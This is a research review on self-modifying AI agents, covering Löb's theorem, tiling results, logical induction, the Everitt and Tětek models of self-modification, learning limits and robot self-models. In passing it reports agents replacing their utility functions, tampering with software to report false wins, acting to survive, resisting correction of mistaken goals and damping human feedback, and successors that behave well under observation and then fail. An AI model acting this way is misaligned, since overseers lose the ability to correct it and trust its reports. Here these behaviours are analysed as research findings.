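Line 1 comes from the verifier's code, and line 3 is what the agent needs. Line 2 is the problem, even though anyone who uses *T* presumably believes what it proves. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if *T* ⊢ □*A* → *A*, then *T* ⊢ *A*. Line 2 would therefore make *T* prove that every action is safe, including the worst one. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, *T* would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst policy there is. If *T* had line 2 for all statements, not only those about safety, *A* could be 0 = 1, and *T* would prove a contradiction, from which everything follows.

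Löb's theorem relies on three facts about provability in theories like ZFC. If *T* proves *A*, it also proves □*A*. *T* proves that □(*A* → *B*) implies □*A* → □*B*. And *T* proves □*A* → □□*A*. The proof also needs a sentence *L* that is equivalent in *T* to □*L* → *A*, or "if *T* proves this sentence, then *A*". Such a sentence exists for much the same reason that a program can obtain its own text. Now suppose that *T* ⊢ □*A* → *A*. Then *T* proves each of these lines:

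(4) □*L* → □(□*L* → *A*), because *L* implies □*L* → *A*

(5) □*L* → (□□*L* → □*A*), from line 4 and the second fact

(6) □*L* → □□*L*, from the third fact

(7) □*L* → □*A*, from lines 5 and 6

(8) □*L* → *A*, from line 7 and the supposition

(9) *L*, because it is equivalent to line 8

(10) □*L*, from line 9 and the first fact

(11) *A*, from lines 8 and 10

So *T* can prove □*A* → *A* only if it can already prove *A*. An agent that uses *T* can rely on its successor's proof that an action is safe only if the agent could have proved the action safe itself. It could examine every action the successor might take, but Vinge's principle implies that this is unrealistic for a more capable successor.

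This is the Löbian obstacle, and it applies even to an agent that wants to leave its code alone, since Fallenstein and Soares treat keeping the same code as one more choice of successor. They argue that it also stops a Gödel machine from switching to another Gödel machine that uses the same theory. The problem also arises outside mathematical theories. Many logics of knowledge include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, written □*A* → *A*, where □ means "the agent knows". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they include self-referential sentences. It presents two alternatives that avoid the problem, but any such alternative has to give up at least one ingredient of the proof.

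### Trust that comes too easily

The procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky also described in 2013, shows how adding line 2 as an axiom can go wrong even without obviously strange sentences like *L*. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, an agent wants a button to get pressed but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, the same code will face the same choice at the next step.

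If the agent waits, its successor will either press the button at the next step or have a proof that somebody will press it later. If the agent trusts such proofs, it can conclude that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Line 2 lets the agent formalize this reasoning as a proof in *T*. The agent can't do this in plain ZFC, so it takes its default action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is what prevents the paradox in ZFC, and that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

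The paradox depends on having no deadline. If the agent has only ten steps, the tenth version must press the button, so the ninth can correctly reason that waiting is fine. A reward that shrinks with each delay also solves the problem, because pressing the button at once is then best. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* admits that the paradox is hard to take seriously, since infinite decision problems seem unlikely and many methods of reasoning fail on them. That objection is fair for the button problem itself, but an agent that accepts the argument has proved something false, so the theory it reasons with can't be relied on for statements about safety either.

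### Changing the theory at each rewrite

Löb's theorem applies when the agent and its successor use the same theory, so the simplest response is to give the successor a weaker one. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, and let each *T*ₙ₊₁ be *T*ₙ plus axioms stating that whatever *T*ₙ proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₇ can approve a successor that uses *T*₆, which can approve one that uses *T*₅. This makes the agent's argument valid, but after seven rewrites the agent uses *T*₀ and can't justify another rewrite. Starting with a stronger theory only delays this, and if keeping the same code for a second counts as a rewrite, an agent that starts with *T*₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ will reach *T*₀ in less than 12 days.

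The theories don't have to get weaker. Fallenstein and Soares cite a 2013 result by Fallenstein that there is an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true things, each of which can show that the next is right about certain statements. These have the form "for every time *t*, a certain condition holds", where a computer can check the condition for any particular *t*. For example, the condition could be that the AI hasn't destroyed the world by time *t*. An agent that moves along this sequence can approve successors indefinitely.

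In exchange, the agent can't rely on a successor's proofs of other kinds of statement. "There is a time when somebody presses the button" doesn't have the right form, so the result doesn't justify procrastinating. A comparison of total rewards over an infinite future doesn't have the right form either, but Fallenstein and Soares show how to convert it if later rewards count for less and less. At any finite time, the agent can calculate the most that all remaining rewards could add, so it can replace one claim about two infinite totals with a series of claims about finite ones.

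Parametric polymorphism, another of Fallenstein's ideas, lets every version use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. It also has an axiom that if κ is greater than zero, whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Suppose each version acts only after proving that its action will keep things safe for κ steps. If κ is zero, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the agent knows that its successor will have proved safety for κ steps, and the axiom lets it conclude that the successor will be safe for κ − 1 steps. If the agent's own step is also safe, that makes κ steps.

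Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the statement the successor proves differs slightly from the one the agent concludes. Someone outside the system can substitute any number for κ and infer that the agents will stay safe for that long, but the agent can't, because the theory can't prove even that κ is greater than zero. If the theory could prove that, the axiom would let it prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (or Löb's theorem with *A* as 0 = 1) it would be inconsistent.

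An agent can also avoid the problem by giving its successor less power. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers letting a second agent think but not act, so that the first still chooses the actions. For a self-modifying program, this could mean forbidding changes to certain parts of its code. Amin's tower of interpreters uses a similar strategy by keeping its proof checker fixed. The fixed part stays trustworthy if it was trustworthy to begin with, but the agent can never improve it.

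### Proving that a proof will exist

*Working through a small tiling result*, a blog post from 2025, approaches the obstacle by changing what the agent has to prove. In its example, somebody either offers chocolate to a program or shows it another program and asks whether it accepts that program as its successor. The programmer wants the program and all its successors to accept the chocolate.

One natural definition is that a program is good if it takes the chocolate and so does every program in any chain of accepted successors. A program that accepts only successors it can prove good is itself good if its theory is sound, meaning that the theory proves only true things. But the program can't prove this about itself, because it would have to show that every program it can prove good is good. That includes showing that it can't prove a chocolate-refusing program good, which again amounts to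 proving that its own theory is consistent.

The post replaces this with a second definition. A program is good if it takes the chocolate and, for every successor it accepts, a proof exists that the successor is good in the same sense. Now let the program accept exactly those successors *Y* for which it finds a proof of good(*Y*). To prove that it is good itself, it has to show that it takes the chocolate and that, for every *Y*,

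□good(*Y*) → □good(*Y*)

Any statement implies itself, so the program can approve an exact copy of itself without losing logical strength. It can also approve the program from the first attempt.

However, the program can't conclude that its successors will take the chocolate. It can conclude only that proofs of their goodness will exist, and someone else has to assume that those proofs are correct. The method also fails on small variations. For example, the program can't accept a successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, because it can't infer □good(*Y*) from □□good(*Y*). The post calls the solution brittle and notes that somebody had suggested the same idea 13 years earlier.

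### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem concerns certainty, so several researchers have tried replacing proofs with probabilities. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed that a system of probabilities can describe itself almost exactly. If the system gives a statement *A* a probability *P*(*A*) strictly between two numbers, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that *P*(*A*) lies between them.

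The word "strictly" prevents a contradiction over sentences such as "my probability for this sentence is below 50%". If the system gave this sentence 40% and knew it had, it would know that the sentence was true and should give it 100%, and if it gave 60%, it would know that the sentence was false. The only stable value is 50%, as long as the system can't tell whether its value is exactly 50% or very slightly less. The system therefore gives up a tiny amount of precision and gains nearly complete self-knowledge. But no practical computer could run it, and Fallenstein and Soares report that it faces the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems do.

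Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed a computable approach in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day while a separate process proves more theorems. The probabilities act as prices in a market, and the defining condition is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For instance, if the inductor kept undervaluing true statements that followed a simple pattern, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying them.

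Logical inductors have a form of trust in their own later beliefs. On average, they don't expect their probabilities to rise or fall. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that this alone would be too weak. An agent could give a statement a probability of 50% while expecting its later self to reject the statement if it is true and accept it if it is false. The average of its later probabilities would still be 50%, but it would clearly not trust them. The stronger self-trust theorem rules this out:

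𝔼ₙ(φ × *I*) ≳ *p* × 𝔼ₙ(*I*)

Here 𝔼ₙ is the inductor's expectation on day *n*, φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and ≳ means "at least as large, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as *n* grows". *I* is 0 if the inductor's probability for φ on a chosen later day is *p* or less, and rises gradually to 1 as that probability goes above *p*. If *p* is 95%, the theorem means roughly that the inductor is already at least 95% sure of φ, on the assumption that its later self will be more than 95% sure of it.

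The rise has to be gradual because of sentences such as "my later probability for this sentence will be below 95%". If the inductor learned that its later probability would be above 95%, it should conclude that the sentence was false, which is the opposite of trust. Its later probability for such a sentence approaches 95%, where *I* is close to zero, so the theorem requires almost nothing.

An inductor can thus trust conclusions it hasn't reached yet without running into Löb's theorem. However, the guarantee holds only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor would still be a logical inductor if all its probabilities were set to zero on the 23rd day. So the theorem doesn't show that the inductor's trust is justified on any particular day, including the day it has to decide about a rewrite. The later self in the theorem is also the same algorithm after more thinking,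 not a program with different code.

### Tiling results for agents that maximize utility

Arbital's *Vingean reflection* uses repeating tiles on a plane as an analogy for agents that build successors very similar to themselves. Researchers say an agent's properties "tile" if the agent has no motive to change them. *Seeking Collaborators*, which describes the mathematician Abram Demski's research plans, identifies self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modifications. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves tiling theorems for agents that use expected utility instead of formal proofs.

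Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay earns an average of $45. An agent that reconsiders after seeing heads will refuse, because by then paying only loses it $10. If it could, it would rewrite itself before the toss to pay on heads. A UDT agent already pays, so it doesn't need the rewrite.

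The first theorem in *Understanding Trust* covers UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy, with an action for every observation, in one calculation. The theorem assumes that the environment is fair, meaning that utility depends on the agent's behavior and not on whether self-modification produced it. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is another that behaves identically without it. The two have equal utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that settles all its future actions in advance isn't trusting a later version of itself to make decisions.

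UDT 1.0 is more realistic, since it chooses one action at a time while uncertain about the others, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must twice choose between pressing a red button and a green one, and somebody erases its memory of the first press. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is only a 25% chance that it will press green the other time, green is worth $2.50 and red is worth $3.75, so it presses red. It would earn more by pressing green and rewriting itself to press green the other time too, which guarantees $10.

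The main theorem rules out such cases by assumption. Let *V*(*x*) be the expected utility of doing *x* now, and *V*(*x*, *y*) the expected utility of doing *x* now and *y* in some other situation. Let *m* be an action that modifies the agent so that it will do *b* in that other situation, and let *m*′ be an action that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. Finally, let *c* be whatever the agent's own decision rule will choose in the other situation. Then

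*V*(*m*) = *V*(*m*′, *b*) ≤ max *V*(*x*, *y*) ≤ max *V*(*x*, *c*) = max *V*(*x*)

where *x* ranges over actions that don't modify the agent and *y* over all actions. The first equality is a fairness assumption. The first inequality holds because no particular pair of actions can be better than the best pair. The second needs two assumptions: that the agent expects its later choice to be as valuable as the best one, and that what is best on its own is also best in combination. The last equality holds because the agent is certain that it will follow its own rule. Modifying itself is therefore never strictly better than the best alternative.

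The agent doesn't need to know which action *c* is, so the theorem respects Vinge's principle, but only just. Demski and colleagues compare their assumption about the value of *c* to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The theorem covers only modifications that fix the agent's response to a single observation and don't trigger further modifications. It shows that the agent has no reason to override its later choices, but not that the agent could recognize a good rewrite of its reasoning. It also allows the agent to modify itself if two options are equally good.

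*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a follow-up, allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice. If the agent undervalues that choice by at most ε, no self-modification can seem better to it than the best alternative by more than ε. For example, an agent that undervalues its later choice by up to $2 might accept a pointless rewrite, but the apparent gain can't exceed $2. For this apparent gain to disappear, the error must shrink to zero as the agent learns, and it must do so uniformly across the situations that a modification could affect. The result alone doesn't guarantee that any agent will learn this well.

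All these theorems for UDT 1.0 assume that the agent knows which decision rule it follows. The philosopher David Lewis argued that decision theory should also advise partly rational agents who lack self-knowledge. *Coherent Care*, an essay that lays groundwork for a further tiling theorem, replies that someone designing an agent wouldn't deliberately give it false beliefs about itself. It concedes that real agents can be badly mistaken and that many learning processes don't guarantee accurate beliefs, but holds that agents ought to learn about their own behaviour from experience.

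In notes posted online, Demski has since described an attempt to strengthen the theorems by letting UDT agents communicate, and mentioned that the first proof sketch was wrong (abramdemski, 2025). According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from a research training programme, Demski now plans to model human intellectual progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and to ask when the first should trust the second. That would resemble trusting a successor with different code more closely than one inductor's trust in its own later beliefs does.

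### What an agent can know beforehand

An agent that writes its successor's code can know that code exactly before it runs. It can also know some facts about the successor's mechanism, such as that every action must pass through the verifier. It can know constraints on behaviour, such as that merge sort's output will always be in ascending order, and limits on abilities, such as the most comparisons merge sort will need. But if the successor is more capable than the agent, the agent can't list everything it will do in each situation. A self-model built from this knowledge would be good at predicting whether the successor will ever act without a proof, but bad at predicting what it will do tomorrow.

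Even the constraints depend on assumptions that the agent can't fully verify. It has to assume that its theory is sound, as the chocolate example shows, and that its successor will run as written. Fallenstein and Soares's formula has a separate term for the chance that something interferes with the agent, so that its code no longer determines what it does. A proof about the verifier doesn't cover that case.

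An agent may also decide that it can't establish enough about its rewritten self to go ahead. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that whether an AI seeks to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk that an improved AI would have the wrong goals, and giving an improved AI the right ones. An AI that can recognize the risk but can't yet prevent it has a reason not to go ahead. Salib thinks the safer orders are much more likely. The argument isn't a proof, and an agent might still accept the risk if it expected a large enough benefit. But it suggests that the most useful thing to know about a successor is a constraint on its goals.

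An agent that rewrites itself by training a neural network knows less in advance. It can read the training procedure, but it generally can't know the new weights without running that procedure. It could still put a fixed verifier around the network and prove that every action must pass through it. That constraint would hold whatever weights the training produced, as long as the network couldn't bypass the verifier.

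## What goes wrong when an agent rewrites itself on a mistaken self-model?

An agent that can't predict everything its successor will do may still rewrite itself based on its beliefs about the successor. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, shows how much those beliefs matter. In the paper's model, each action also selects the agent's next policy.

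At every step, the agent receives a utility between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ makes later utility count for less, so a utility of 1 received *n* steps from now counts as γⁿ now. With γ = 0.9, an agent that receives a utility of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A policy takes the agent's whole history into account, so a program that plays chess differently as it gains experience can still be following a single policy, without modifying itself.

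### Three ways of judging a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues compare three agents that value the future differently. A hedonistic agent judges each outcome by the goals it will have at that time. An ignorant agent uses its present goals but assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions. A realistic agent also uses its present goals, but predicts that the policy it installs now will choose the next action. If *u* is the present utility function, *u*′ the next one, *π* the present policy and *π*′ the next one, the three agents assign these values to an action:

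hedonistic: 𝔼[*u*′ + γ*V*(*π*)]

ignorant: 𝔼[*u* + γ*V*(*π*)]

realistic: 𝔼[*u* + γ*V*(*π*′)]

𝔼 is the expected value, and *V* is the value of everything after the present step, worked out in the same way.

Suppose the sorting program has two lists to sort, with γ = 0.9. Each correctly sorted list is worth 0.9, and a list in the wrong order is worth nothing. After sorting the first list, the program can rewrite itself once. It could install the routine with the reversed sign, which would free some memory, worth 0.1 immediately. It could instead change its goal so that every output counts as 1. It would then have no reason to sort the second list, so assume that it doesn't. The three agents would calculate these values:

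| Option | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 | 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 | 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 |
| Install the faulty routine | 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 | 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 | 1 + 0 = 1.00 |
| Change the goal | 1 + 0.9 = 1.90 | 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 | 0.9 + 0 = 0.90 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal, the ignorant agent installs the faulty routine, and the realistic agent changes nothing. The realistic agent's figures also show what the program would actually achieve, measured by its original goals, so the ignorant agent expects 1.81 but gets 1.00.

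The ignorant agent's self-model accurately describes the present version, which does sort lists correctly. But the agent mistakenly applies that description to a later step, when a different routine will be running. More information wouldn't necessarily help. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent could have a model of the world that includes self-modification and still evaluate its actions as an ignorant agent does.

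The immediate gain of 0.1 departs from their model, in which utility can't depend on whether the agent has modified itself. Without the gain, the ignorant agent would value the faulty routine at 1.71, the same as changing nothing, and might choose either. A rule of changing its policy only for a strict improvement would then protect it. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved that an agent following this rule will never modify itself. The proof covers ignorant agents as well as realistic ones, so it doesn't show that an agent understands what a rewrite would do. Once the faulty routine comes with a small immediate benefit, the ignorant agent sees a strict improvement and installs it.

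In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic program makes the replacement and no longer tries to win at chess. In the worst case, it then acts only to survive so that it can keep its perfect score. A realistic program keeps its original utility function because it predicts that its successor would win fewer games. It might still tamper with the chess software to make it report false wins, since this would change the program's observations and not its utility function.

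### The main theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem is about realistic agents. If such an agent starts with an optimal policy, then every policy it later installs will choose actions that are just as good by the original goals. In symbols, for every history *h* that the agent can reach,

*Q*₁(*h*, *π*ₜ(*h*)) = *Q*₁(*h*, *π*₁(*h*))

where *Q*₁ is the value of an action according to the first version's goals, *π*₁ is the first policy, and *π*ₜ is the policy at step *t*. The proof works one step at a time. If a new policy would act worse than the first one after some possible observation, installing it would have a lower expected value than keeping the first policy. An optimal agent would therefore not install it.

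The theorem allows harmless rewrites, such as one that makes the program faster without changing its choices. It also allows a new policy that would act terribly in situations the agent will never reach. The theorem improves on Hibbard's result because it needs no rule for breaking ties. A realistic agent's successors will act well whichever of several equally good options the agent picks.

This depends on the assumptions that the agent always finds the best action and knows exactly which policy each rewrite will install. To value that policy correctly, it must also know the policy's consequences, but Vinge's principle and the Löbian obstacle both limit what an agent can know about a more capable successor. The theorem also assumes that rewriting takes no resources and that the environment doesn't respond to it. Finally, the theorem's standard is the first version's goals. If the designers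 got those goals wrong, a realistic agent will resist correction. Everitt and colleagues say it may also stop learning what its goals should be, or remove its tendency to explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

### Small errors that grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop the assumption of perfect rationality. They consider an agent that chooses slightly worse actions than the best one, has a slightly wrong utility function, has slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, or discounts the future too heavily. For each of these four imperfections, they work out how much value the agent could lose from a given step onwards.

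If the size of the error is ε, the worst-case losses for the first three are:

choosing badly: min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)) at step *t*

wrong utility function: 2ε/(1 − γ)

wrong beliefs: 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

Only the loss from choosing badly depends on the time step *t*. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss from a wrong utility function is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10, and the loss from wrong beliefs is at most 1.65, however long the agent runs. The loss from choosing badly starts at 0.01 but can reach 0.10 by step 23, 1.03 by step 45, and the full 10 by step 67.

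The growth comes from discounting. The first version accepts any plan whose value is within 0.01 of the best. A loss one step later counts 0.9 times as much, so it can accept a successor that will lose 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011. That successor can accept one that will lose about 0.012. The loss keeps growing by about 11% at each step until it reaches the maximum possible.

Tětek and colleagues construct a series of policies that comes close to this limit. Suppose one action is always worth 1 and the other is always worth 0, and each policy installs the next. With the same numbers, the first 66 policies take the good action, and every later policy takes the bad one. The first version accepts the whole series because, at the start, the losses from step 67 onwards have a total discounted value of only 0.0096. An observer who tested the agent during the first 66 steps would see it take the good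 action every time.

Heavier discounting speeds up the decline. With γ = 0.5, the limit reaches the maximum loss by step 9, while with γ = 0.99, this takes more than 900 steps.

These limits apply to the average over possible outcomes. An agent with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 could accept a successor that performs perfectly 999 times in 1,000 but gets no utility after one rare first observation. The rare case loses 9 units of utility, but the expected loss is only 0.009.

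Errors of knowledge don't grow, because every version optimizes perfectly using the same slightly wrong knowledge. The main theorem then implies that later versions are as good as the first by that fixed standard. The error can still be very large, though. Suppose the right discount factor is 0.99 but the agent uses 0.9. It will prefer a utility of 1 for seven steps and nothing afterward to nothing for seven steps and a utility of 1 forever after, because it values them at 5.2 and 4.8. With the right discount factor, they are worth 6.8 and 93.2.

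A mistaken self-model can lead an agent to choose badly, though it is not one of the four imperfections. If an agent misjudges the value of each possible successor by at most 0.005, the one it picks will be at most 0.01 worse than the best, so the growing limit applies. The danger is greatest if each version makes new errors about the next. Knowing about the problem may not solve it. Tětek and colleagues note that an agent that knows the size of its own errors must still use its imperfect reasoning to decide what to do about them.

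How serious the growth is depends on why the agent discounts the future. If the designers care that much less about later steps, they lose at most 0.01 by their own standard, so the growth needn't worry them. But designers often add a discount factor because planning over a long future is too hard to compute. They would then care about step 67 as much as step 1, and the first version's calculation would understate the loss. The result is a worst-case limit. An agent whose errors are random might drift much more slowly, but Tětek and colleagues leave that case to future work.

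### Rewrites that make learning unreliable

A rewrite can also damage an agent's ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study learners that can change their own learning rules, the range of patterns they can represent, their architecture, the machine they run on and the procedure that approves changes. They define the utility–learning tension as a mismatch between what makes a change attractive to the agent and what the agent needs in order to keep learning reliably.

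An agent might change itself only when it can prove that its utility will rise immediately. Even if the proof is valid, the change can be harmful, because the agent measures its utility on limited evidence. Suppose it has ten test examples, each with one of two labels, and tries 1,024 rules that label examples at random. On average, one of them will get all ten right. If the agent installs that rule, it might model itself as labeling examples perfectly, when it will be right only half the time on new ones.

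The usual protection is to limit how many patterns the learner can fit. The standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Suppose a learner separates points on a line into two groups, according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative. A polynomial of degree *d* can change sign at most *d* times. Polynomials of degree *d* can therefore label any *d* + 1 points in every possible way, but they can't give alternating labels to *d* + 2 points, so the VC dimension is *d* + 1.

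Each time the learner raises the degree of its polynomial, it can fit its examples at least as well as before, so each change can look like an improvement. But with 20 examples and a degree of 19, it can fit any labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no longer evidence that it has learned anything. If nothing limits the degree, no number of examples guarantees reliable learning.

The theorem concerns the family of all rules in every version that the agent could reach by its own method of approving changes. Reliable learning is possible for every distribution of data if and only if this family has a finite VC dimension. Reliable means that, with enough examples, the learner will very probably do almost as well as the best rule in the family.

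Limiting each version of an agent separately isn't enough if the agent can rewrite itself. Suppose each version contains only one rule. Its VC dimension is 0, because one rule can't give the same example two different labels. But if the agent can rewrite itself to contain any rule, the combined family of rules is unlimited, and rewriting becomes a way of learning without limits.

Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it reduces the error on separate validation data by more than chance could explain, plus a fixed margin, and keeps the new version within a family whose size the designers limited in advance. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least the margin. If the error starts at 30%, the best possible error is 10% and the margin is 2 percentage points, the agent can make at most ten changes. The agent must not be able to weaken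 these tests, so they must either be in a fixed kernel or apply the same limit to any changes to the tests.

The theorem is about guarantees, and an agent without one may still learn well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do much better than this kind of theory predicts. Their proof that an agent will destroy its own guarantee also needs strong assumptions, including that a more flexible version is always available and that the agent's utility directly rewards flexibility. An agent that values only accuracy might stop adding flexibility much earlier.

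### Learning about oneself after a rewrite

An agent that rebuilds its self-model after a rewrite also has to learn from limited evidence, using tests of itself to choose among descriptions of what it might now be. If it knows that the rewrite could have produced only a few kinds of successor, it may be able to tell them apart with a modest number of tests. But no fixed number of tests will be enough if the rewrite could have produced anything, as with Moore's black box when nobody knows how many states it has. Limiting what a rewrite can produce therefore also makes it easier for the agent to learn what it has become.

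A rewrite may also change the part of the agent that would learn that its self-model is wrong. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that an agent can keep performing well while becoming less able to learn from correction. For example, it might change its learning rule so that task rewards still have a strong effect but human feedback has almost none. The paper is about correction from people and the environment, but evidence that a self-model is wrong is also a kind of correction. An agent that had stopped responding to such evidence could test itself thoroughly and still keep its old self-model.

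In a small experiment, Wang and colleagues trained two copies of a classifier on artificial data, stopping one early and training the other for longer. The copies had almost the same accuracy, 91.7% and 91.5%, but the gap between test loss and training loss was 0.030 for the first and 0.058 for the second. After the same small amount of corrective training, accuracy on new correction examples rose by 0.50 percentage points in the first copy and 0.44 in the second. This is weak evidence, because the reported uncertainties on those gains were 0.39 and 0.33 points, and neither copy had rewritten itself. Research on loss of plasticity gives better support for the general idea, since it has found that neural networks can become worse at learning new things after long training.

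### The assumption of unlimited power

Unlike Everitt and Tětek's agents, real agents can't change themselves however and whenever they like. A program may have access to only some of its files, and training a new network may take weeks. These limits could make the results seem irrelevant to practical systems.

Everitt and colleagues say they deliberately exaggerate an agent's power to modify itself. If a realistic agent makes no harmful change when every change is available, it should also make none when only some are. Tětek and colleagues likewise treat unlimited power as the worst case, and add that an agent in a complex environment might gain almost unlimited power over a long time by combining limited changes.

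This reply works for the guarantees, because removing options other than staying the same can't make a realistic agent choose something worse than staying the same. It doesn't show that the worst losses will occur in practice. An agent with only a few possible rewrites may not be able to choose a series of policies that behaves well for 66 steps and then fails.

The models also make the agents' situation easier by giving them perfect control over each change. Everitt and colleagues count it as self-modification when a Mars rover damages its computer by driving into a rock. In their formal model, the rover would choose its next policy separately from where to drive, so it would never have to accept damage as a side effect of driving. Tětek and colleagues call unlimited power to self-modify the worst case only in comparison with power that is limited but still perfectly controlled. The guarantees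 therefore don't cover an agent that changes itself by training a neural network without knowing which policy the training will produce.

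## Can a changed system rebuild its self-model by testing itself?

An agent that can't predict what a change will do can test the result afterwards. Roboticists tried this long before anyone tried it with language models. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that inferred the layout of its own body from its movements, then revised its self-model after losing part of a leg. This wasn't self-modification, because the robot didn't cause the damage, but the damage still left it with an obsolete self-model and no record of what had changed.

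### Choosing informative movements

The robot had eight motorized joints and two sensors that measured the tilt of its main body. It started without any information about how its limbs fitted together. Its self-models were simulated bodies, each with eight limbs in some arrangement, and it improved them in a loop:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. It searches for 15 simulated bodies that would have tilted in nearly the same way.
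3. It looks for a movement about which these candidates disagree as much as possible.
4. It makes that movement, adds the result to its data and returns to step 2.

Suppose three candidates remain: a body with four full-length legs, one with a short left leg and one with a short right leg. If all three predict that a movement will tip the robot forward by 5°, trying that movement won't help to choose between them. If they predict that another movement will tip it by 0°, 8° to the left and 8° to the right, a single trial could rule out two of them.

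Each run allowed 16 physical movements. In 13 of 30 runs, the robot ended with a model that had the correct arrangement of limbs. Two versions that moved at random, with the same number of movements and about as much computing, did so in 7 and 8 runs. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg, and the robot started again from its best earlier model. The damaged leg was 9.7 cm long. The robot's estimate was off by an average of 2.2 cm, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm for the random versions. It used a revised model to find a new gait in simulation, and that gait moved the real robot forward.

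Even the better method got the body plan wrong in more than half of its runs, and the robot had no direct way to detect the error. It could only measure how much its candidate models disagreed. Runs with less disagreement tended to have smaller errors, but the correlation was only 0.425. The second task, after the damage, was easier than it sounds because the researchers kept the arrangement of limbs fixed and let only their sizes vary. The robot therefore didn't have to work out whether any limbs had moved or come loose.

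The loop needs fewer physical trials because it uses simulated ones, about 250,000 to 300,000 per run. Earlier robots had tried to recover by making huge numbers of real movements. As Bongard told Scientific American, a planetary rover can't do that, because "it may damage itself further or fall off a cliff". In *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025), the robot records its motion while trying to walk with its usual gait, instead of making special test movements, and compares the recording with simulations of likely kinds of damage.

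But a robot can regain its abilities without rebuilding its self-model. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) switches off a fifth of the actuators in simulated soft robots, tries new actuator timings and keeps whichever scores best. The search doesn't diagnose the fault. Good performance after damage therefore doesn't prove that a system has an accurate self-model.

### Newer body models

The 2006 self-models were simple stick figures, according to Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves*. The same laboratory has since given a robot arm a much more detailed self-model. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; journal version 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson trained neural networks to predict from the arm's joint angles whether it occupies a given point in space. They used 10,000 images for training and validation, taken by one fixed camera as the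 arm moved.

The self-model can also predict the image that the camera should see. To imitate damage, Hu and colleagues replaced one of the arm's links with a bent one, and the predicted images stopped matching the real ones. They then retrained the model on between 10 and 10,000 new images, and its predictions moved towards the bent shape. The mismatch indicates when the self-model needs rebuilding. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that improve after deployment, describes an earlier legged robot whose self-model could detect damage by the same kind of comparison.

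Rebuilding can be fast if the possible changes are familiar. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) built a soft robot wrist from six flexible plastic actuators with a lattice structure. Its self-model estimates the forces on the wrist from the wrist's shape, which an internal camera observes. The researchers cut some lattice links, melted others and glued some back together. After each change, the wrist needed 60 seconds of data and 4.5 seconds of computing to refit its self-model.

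The speed comes from a network that the researchers had already trained on about six hours of data from intact and damaged actuators. The network makes 30 force predictions, each for a different pattern of damage, and the wrist only has to find the right weights for them. Fitting those weights also requires correct force values, which came from a separate sensor.

Avtges and colleagues tested every version of the self-model on all five states of the wrist, which comes close to measuring obsolescence directly. On average, a model fitted to the wrist's current state had 49% less error than models fitted to other states. In one task, the wrist had to guide an arm along a curved surface by touch. It kept contact for 85% of the path both before the damage and after refitting, but with the old self-model it lost the surface before the end.

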